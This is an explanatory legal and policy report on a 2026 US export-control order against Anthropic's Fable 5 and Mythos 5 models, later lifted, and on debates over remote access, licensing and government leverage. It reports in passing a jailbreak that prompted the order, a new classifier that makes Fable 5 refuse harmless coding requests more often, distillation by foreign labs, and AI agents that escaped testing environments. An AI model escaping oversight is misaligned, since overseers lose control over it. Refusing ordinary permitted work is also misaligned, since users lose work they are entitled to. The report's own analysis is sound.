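Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented." Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

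Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane. The company would proactively look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Their precise terms are not public. Anthropic's own announcement that day was more detailed. The company undertook to:

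- give designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its threat reports before publishing them;
- set up teams and set aside computing power for joint security research with the government;
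- work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is hard to tell how much of this was new, because Anthropic included work from nearly two years of existing cooperation on testing. None of these commitments lets the government formally veto a release.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. As a result, Fable 5 now rejects harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

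The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong." Spencer Fane repeats the finding, but Anthropic's announcement seems to be its only public source, and the company had an obvious interest in reporting it. If the report is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on June 12. It would also mean that the new classifier only modestly improved a strong system, which makes it less convincing as the main reason for the withdrawal. FOX Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

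To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four measures: how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the third, since the company itself called the technique relatively simple. Anthropic did not explain how the four scores would combine, so the two sides could have disagreed about June 12 even with the scale.

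The department kept the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," according to the letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The department would judge for itself whether Anthropic had broken its commitments, which are not public.

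From June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners abroad. It nevertheless restored access only for the US organizations approved on June 26 and continued to coordinate with the government on the remaining partners, foreign and American. This may be because Lutnick could reimpose the requirement with another letter, which gave Anthropic good reason to seek the government's agreement even where the law no longer required it.

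## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export under US law?

Letting a foreigner use a hosted model was probably not an export under US law as of December 2026, although no court has ruled on the question. Lutnick treated it as an export in his June 12 letter, and he kept that position when he withdrew the license requirement. His June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), released Anthropic from needing a license for transfers "including deemed export or deemed reexport, of the Mythos or Fable models." The department could still use the same theory against another developer.

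The June 12 order was lawful only if Lutnick had a legal power broad enough to cover every foreign person. A user's access also had to count as an export, reexport or in-country transfer, because those are the acts ECRA allows the department to control.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is the better basis for a worldwide requirement because it does not depend on a particular country or end use. But the statute applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. The department does not appear to have completed that process for frontier models. Kessler testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, which makes it less likely that the process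 was completed.

Section 744.22 of the EAR is narrower. According to Mayer Brown, it lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in a country of concern. These countries include China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Harvard Law Review, it was odd that Lutnick based an order against all foreign nationals on a regulation about a short list of countries.

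The best defense of his choice is that diversion can start anywhere. A Chinese intelligence service might hide its identity behind a shell company in Singapore or a stolen login in Germany. BIS reasoned similarly when it applied its 2025 control on model weights worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk.

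Even so, a requirement that covers every foreign person in every country is hard to call a control on specific exports. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for it. When BIS writes to chip companies about sales to China, it usually names particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick could have followed that practice by requiring a license only for users in the listed countries and for resellers that BIS had reason to suspect. Section 744.22 would support a letter of that kind, if access is an export at all, but it gives much weaker support for requiring a license before a nurse in Toronto can use Fable 5.

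Both provisions also require a controlled item, and it is not obvious what the item was. It may have been the model itself, but Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, such as equipment or software. Lutnick did not identify anything that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition contains the word "models," but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it offers the department little help.

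### Why a prompt is probably not an export

BIS sometimes answers companies' questions about its rules in advisory opinions. Three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concern software that customers use over the internet. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote access to such software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on the opinions, and all three were still on the agency's website at the end of June 2026.

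An advisory opinion binds BIS less firmly than a regulation does, and the agency can change its position. The department might also argue that the opinions are out of date, since BIS wrote them for programs that could not find security flaws and write code to exploit them. But courts generally expect an agency to acknowledge and explain a change of position, especially when companies have built their businesses on the old one. Lutnick does not seem to have acknowledged or explained any change.

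The EAR's definition of "release" supports the same conclusion, because inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals the technology inside. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal its technology, and that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review applied the rule to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and get replies but never see the weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, an Indian student in Chicago who used the model received no controlled technology, so there was no deemed export and the department had no authority to cut the student off.

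Anthropic engineers who work directly with the weights do have access to the technology, and both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein consider this the clearest case for a control. A letter limited to weights would therefore have been much easier to defend. But it would have shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic while leaving ordinary users in Beijing or Moscow legally unaffected, the reverse of what officials wanted.

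If the customer is in Brazil, the department can also rely on the ordinary definition of an export. But only the model's answer leaves the country, so the department would have to show that the answer is itself a controlled item or is effectively a copy of the model.

Harvard Law Review also bases an argument on the exclusion of object code from the deemed export rule. A skilled person can reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. If BIS does not treat handing over a complete working program as a release of its source code, it is hard to see why it should treat answering a prompt as a release of the model. This comparison helps the student in Chicago more than the customer in Brazil, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports inside the United States. A company that sends controlled object code to Brazil has still exported it.

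The exception for published software is a weaker defense because it would require Anthropic to have made the weights public, which it never did. The defense is plausible according to Harvard Law Review, because the exception covers widely disseminated software, but Fable 5's many users only had accounts. Mythos 5 fits the exception even less well because only selected partners could use it.

### What the government could say in reply

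Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as physical goods. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless started from this point and found the government's case persuasive. Loveless argued that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability the controls exist to govern, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners its cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

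This is a good argument for the power to control frontier models, and Anthropic does not really dispute it, but it does not establish that a user receives the model. For instance, BIS can control an advanced machine tool without treating every foreign customer who orders a part made on it as having received the tool. Loveless's reasoning about urgency has the same gap, because the need to act quickly cannot make a service an export.

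The department could argue that distillation makes hosted access similar to an export of the weights, because a foreign laboratory that trains its own model on enough of a hosted model's answers may gain many of the abilities that a copy of the weights would have given it. As evidence that this risk is real, the department could cite Anthropic's warning that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from Anthropic's models in this way.

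But very few users do anything like this. A lawyer in Toronto who asks for summaries of contracts is not extracting the model, which would take an enormous number of well-chosen prompts even to begin. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation is only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. BIS also considered distillation in its 2025 rule on weights and still did not restrict access through APIs. Distillation could justify a license requirement for suspicious bulk use, or for laboratories known to have copied models before, but not for other users.

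Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers, rather than its weights, might be the controlled technology. Technology in the legal sense is information, so an answer might qualify if it contained, for example, what someone needs to develop software for cyberattacks. The answer plainly reaches the user, so the department would not have to stretch the meaning of "release." If the user were in Brazil, the answer would also have left the United States.

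This is the department's best argument, but it covers only some of a model's answers. An American engineer who explains controlled chipmaking technology to a foreign client over the phone has exported it, but nobody thinks engineers need a license to take calls from foreigners in general. By the same reasoning, Anthropic might need a license to give a foreign user certain exploit code, but not to help that user write a cover letter. Some security answers would also fall outside the control because they repeat published information, and Anthropic maintained that the flaws in Amazon's report were already known.

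Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's order named the two models but no category of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help to develop. BIS would also have been restricting access to dangerous answers that had not been written yet, because the models might produce them later, which again looks like potential access.

Rozenshtein recognized that to support a complete ban under his theory, the department would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so only a ban on all foreign use would block the dangerous ones. The legal case would then depend on the factual dispute about the jailbreak, where the published evidence favors Anthropic. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible," but he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and did not know which provisions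 Lutnick had cited.

The choice of theory matters to companies other than Anthropic. Mayer Brown describes a broad reading of the letter, under which any business might need licenses if it lets foreigners use an AI service or has foreign employees who maintain its AI systems. The firm also describes a narrow reading, under which BIS was only trying to control what these two models could produce for an attacker. The department has not said which reading it intended.

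### Other ways to control access

BIS could have put the models on the Commerce Control List instead of writing to one company. The 2025 entry for weights was still in the regulations in June, although Harvard Law Review thought BIS had rescinded it, closing this route. But the entry would not have helped much, because it did not restrict hosted access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items that it has not yet classified, and publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Other developers would then at least know which models were controlled, but BIS would still have to show that a user in Brazil had received a controlled item.

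Sanctions law deals with services more directly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions programs, has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. A similar rule could cover access to hosted models, and the government would not have to argue that the weights had been transferred.

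OFAC, however, has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it could not have imposed the same restriction on Anthropic in an afternoon. Harvard Law Review considered whether the government could use Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. That order mainly addresses technology coming into the United States, and officials who use it must determine which countries or persons are adversaries. They would have difficulty including Canada and every Canadian. The Commerce Department also cannot simply adopt OFAC's treatment of cloud services, because the EAR rest on a different statute.

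Congress has also limited IEEPA through the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. The argument is easier to make for the answers, which are mostly text, than for a running model. But it has a weakness even for answers, because the exception in OFAC's rules covers materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks. The same timing problem undermines the department's theory under the EAR, because BIS would be controlling information that nobody has yet produced.

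### Would a license requirement restrict speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they speak, because an official can then silence someone by refusing or delaying. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. If publishing or sharing model weights is speech, courts could require similar safeguards in any licensing process for them.

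It is unclear whether model weights are speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding. The panel also took no position on object code, which weights resemble more than source code because people cannot learn a developer's ideas by reading them. But researchers do publish, study and modify weights as part of their scientific work, which supports treating them as speech.

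Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems sensible, because deadlines, published criteria and a prompt hearing would make licensing fairer even if the Constitution did not require them. A system that already had them would also be more likely to survive if a court later ruled that they were required. The June 12 order came with no published standard for approval and no promise of a hearing.

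Hosted access raises a somewhat different speech claim, because a user receives words rather than weights. The First Amendment gives little protection to foreigners abroad, but it generally protects foreigners who live in the United States, and it gives Americans some right to receive information. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool can do, and that any effect on speech was incidental. That argument is stronger for exploit code than for Fable 5's other output.

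### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

A customer took the dispute to court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal district court in Washington, D.C., on June 23, 2026. Legion is American, but according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The order would have barred them from using Fable 5 even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

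According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. Legion's main argument about export law, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that no existing control classification covers access to an AI model in the cloud. Legion also argued that other frontier models share the ability that worried officials, which is reviewing code for vulnerabilities.

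The classification argument is not decisive, because section 744.22 allows BIS to require a license for any item subject to the EAR, including one without its own entry on the control list. Legion would have done better to focus on whether access was an export at all. Lutnick had relied on ECRA, but Legion also brought a claim under IEEPA. It probably did so to invoke the Berman Amendment, because its complaint argued that the models and their answers were informational materials. ECRA also limits court review of export control decisions, which was an obstacle to Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act.

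Legion also had to show that it could sue over a letter addressed to someone else. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" but was obeying the government under threat of penalties. To support an injunction, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company cut off from a frontier model could not recover what it lost to competitors.

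As far as the public record shows, the government never had to defend its theory in court. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment when Legion sued. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, and there is no sign that the government filed an answer or that the judge ruled before then. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's three lawyers at the firm, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Spencer Fane's criticism of the June 30 letter, described earlier, came from a firm that had represented a plaintiff against the government.

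Legion might have argued that the dispute was not over, since Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the requirement back. But it was a small company whose service was working again, so it had little reason to pay to litigate the point. The next challenge will probably have to wait for another order. If the department withdraws that order within weeks too, the case may also end without a ruling.

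### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument by giving BIS express power over remote access. The House passed a bill to do so, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The vote came five months before the letter to Anthropic, and the main concern was Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

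The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would nevertheless cover much more than chips. It would add remote access to the acts that ECRA allows the Commerce Department to control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would extend the penalties to match. Four conditions would have to be met:

- a foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction;
- the access runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
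- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. A hosted frontier model would probably qualify, because the user's prompt uses the weights and chips on the server. The bill does not require the user to be abroad. If the server were in Virginia, an Indian student in Chicago would meet the third condition, as would a customer in Brazil. The department would no longer need the deemed export rule to regulate the student's access.

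Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The policy institute IAPS explains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill covers only infrastructure services, meaning the rental of raw computing power to train a model. It would not cover a company that trained the same model through a cloud provider's managed platform, so IAPS recommends broadening the text. Sending prompts to a finished model is even further from what the bill describes.

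| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 7, 2025 | December 17, 2025 |
| Covers | Remote access by foreign persons to any item under US jurisdiction, if the Secretary finds a serious risk | Remote access through cloud infrastructure services |
| Would probably reach a user's prompts | Yes | No |
| Last recorded action | The Senate received it on January 13, 2026 | The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee on December 17, 2025 |

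The last actions in the table come from Congress Docket's and WTFVote's records of the *Remote Access Security Act*, which date from June 2026. Neither bill appears to have moved since, and neither is law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass one of them or attach its terms to another bill first.

Opponents of the June order see the bill as an admission that BIS does not yet have this power. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer this, and the sponsors' explanation supports it. Senator Dave McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar still described remote computing as a loophole in existing controls when they introduced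 a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. That bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

The inference has limits, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. IAPS says this bill would "clarify" BIS's authority as well as close a gap. A House vote in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018, and courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law. The three advisory opinions are better evidence, because BIS explained in them how far its rules went. The agency's more recent conduct is consistent with those opinions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* recounts some 15 years of efforts by BIS to clarify how its controls apply to cloud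 computing, and BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centers attached the license requirement to the chips.

If the House text became law, a company in Anthropic's position would lose its best legal argument and gain few safeguards. The bill would require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely economic effect. The committees could not block those regulations. A letter to a single company is not a regulation, so the Secretary might not have to tell the committees about it.

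## Who decides on licenses and exemptions, and what limits their discretion?

Formally, four departments share the decision on a US export license, and a dispute among them can go as high as the President. But in 2026, a few senior officials made the most important decisions about frontier models outside this process, by letter or informal request, and neither the courts nor Congress could easily review them.

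### An ordinary license application

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a university in India applies to BIS, describing the item, the buyer and the planned use. BIS then follows Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995. It has nine days to decide the application itself, send it back, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department may review any application and has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS can assume it does not object.

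Most applications end there because the departments agree. If they disagree, the case moves up through three committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | BIS | 9 |
| Review | Defense, State and Energy make recommendations | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
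| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal, no deadline to decide |

The periods add up to 90 days, which is also the order's overall limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. A case can take much longer because the limit doesn't count time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government.

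Commerce chairs all three committees, but the other departments can outvote it on the upper two. ECRA also allows a majority vote on the Operating Committee when the dispute concerns emerging or foundational technology, the category that Lutnick invoked for Anthropic's models. Before BIS denies a license, it has to explain its reasons and give the applicant 20 days to respond.

### A letter to one company

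BIS can use an is-informed letter to impose a license requirement on a company before the company applies for a license. Executive Order 12981 governs applications, so it does not oblige BIS to consult the other departments before imposing the requirement. BIS need not give public notice, and it can inform the company orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

The regulations leave these notices to a deputy assistant secretary. Lutnick, several ranks higher, sent the June letters to Anthropic himself. If Anthropic had applied for licenses in the ordinary way, Defense, State and Energy could have reviewed the applications and appealed decisions they disliked. Anthropic obtained relief through negotiation instead. As far as is publicly known, no committee voted on which organizations went into the annex of June 26.

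This matters especially for exemptions, because an applicant who is refused a license learns the reasons and can change the proposed sale to address them, while an organization missing from the annex could do neither.

### Where the decisions were made in 2026

The Treasury Department has no seat on the license committees, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard Amazon's warning and argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before Lutnick sent his first letter.

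Treasury's role was explicit by the autumn. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release about its new rule on foreign data centers, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. ECRA directs the Commerce Secretary to run the control system in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and other agencies as appropriate. That wording lets Treasury advise, but it is much less usual for an agency to announce that someone else wrote its rule, and BIS did not explain why it did. One formal finding in the rule still came from Lutnick, who determined that five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

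Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Its name uses the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Lutnick is not one of the four leaders. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

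*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It therefore cannot issue a license requirement or grant an exemption, but its members can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Michael's department reviews export license applications.

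When the Force adopted its charter on October 15, it began a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes how its leaders divided the work. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the companies' voluntary safety commitments. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the October 15 meeting, but the leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents, weak corrective measures or "a failure to take responsibility." They did not publish a standard for what counts as late or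 weak.

### Gatekeeping without a license

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, Trump had set up a gentler way for the government to see frontier models early. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order of June 2, gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model." The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

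Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was likely to cross the threshold. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the reduction "a minor win for the tech industry" in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

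Trump also stated in the section on frontier models that nothing in it authorizes mandatory government licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee stressed this point in its summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). Anyone who read the order in early June could reasonably have concluded that the administration would not make developers get permission.

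Lutnick's June 12 letter did not strictly contradict the order. The limit means only that the section itself does not create a licensing power, and Lutnick claimed a power he already had under ECRA. Trump also specified that nobody could enforce the order in court. But the two documents are hard to reconcile as policy. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that neither the order nor a companion national security memorandum mentioned export controls. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, while BIS had asserted sweeping authority over access to models.

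With the annex of June 26, officials and Anthropic settled which organizations would get a powerful model first, which is close to what the framework was supposed to achieve by agreement. But Anthropic negotiated under a license requirement that had already taken its product off the market.

Semafor's report on the Anthropic letter noted that OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release on the same day, at the government's request. There is no public sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter. Officials had influenced who could use the model, as they had with Anthropic's, but OpenAI's customers had weaker grounds to object. Legion LegalTech could point to a government order when it sued over Fable 5. A company that complies with a request has made its own decision, so a court would find it hard to identify a government act to set aside.

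The administration extended this informal approach in the autumn. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves." The accord had no penalties or deadlines, although Trump called it "morally binding."

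The deadlines were set on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed, by December 31, to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

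The officials who supervise the accord have also said what they might do to companies that do not cooperate, so this is relevant to licensing even though none of it restricts exports.

### Bargained exemptions for chips

The government has been making deals over export licenses for chips longer than for models, and its past deals show what it tends to ask for.

| Arrangement | Who benefits | What the government obtained |
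|---|---|---|
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and their American suppliers | Security conditions and promises of investment |
| H20 licenses for China, August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | A promised 15 percent of revenue from the sales |
| H200 rule for China, January 2026 | Exporters that make the required certifications | Supply and security conditions, and a 25 percent tariff |
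| Requirement for five countries, November 2026 | Companies with headquarters in the United States | Reports from the exporter |

The H20 episode resembles what later happened to Anthropic. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the government told the company it needed a license. Nvidia lobbied, and in July officials said they would grant licenses. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation setting out this payment.

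Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that put the policy into effect on January 15, covers chips below two technical limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Besides the sales cap and the laboratory test described earlier, the exporter has to certify that:

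- sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- chip factories will not divert capacity that would otherwise serve American customers;
- the buyer screens its own customers, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These conditions do not include a payment, and there are legal reasons not to add one. ECRA prohibits the government from charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

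The administration collects the government's share through an import tariff, which avoids formally taxing an export or charging for a license. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from a third country and required testing inside the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China under the new policy. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exceptions for most chips that stay for domestic use.

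The testing also has a security purpose, because it confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. A security purpose for the tariff is harder to find, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese military after Nvidia has paid 25 percent on it. The revenue also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

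In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, which is also odd from a security point of view. A Chinese company would have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where American officials could probably inspect them more easily.

In the Gulf, the United States asked for investment. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The 2025 framework would have given it a default quota of about 50,000 high-end chips in total through 2027. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent,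 to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. Countries now learn their allowances by negotiating, rather than from quotas in a published rule as the framework had planned.

The November 2026 data center rule moved partly back toward general rules. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 high-end chips by the conversion used for the 2025 framework. BIS adds together data centers that work as one network. An operator that already provides Chinese companies with more than the threshold has 90 days, until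 February 17, 2027, to get a license or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions."

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent companies have headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one.

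BIS has some security reasons for the distinction. American courts can easily reach American parent companies, and BIS can question their executives. But ownership is a crude measure of diversion risk, because a company's nationality does not show how well it screens its customers. The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five large markets. The criterion is at least public, and every company that meets it can use the exemption, which was not true of the annex of June 26.

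### Leverage over companies

Critics charge that the government uses export controls to pressure AI companies on other matters. The best evidence is an October interview with The Information in which an official, Emil Michael, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, adds that a White House official had already named export controls as one possible means of pressure.

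Michael cited the events of June as proof that the government would act. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's side told Axios that more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter. Michael told the story to show other companies what could happen to them, and that purpose matters more than the disagreement about timing.

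Michael is also involved in an older dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The designation came in March 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media, and that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The White House later told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic.

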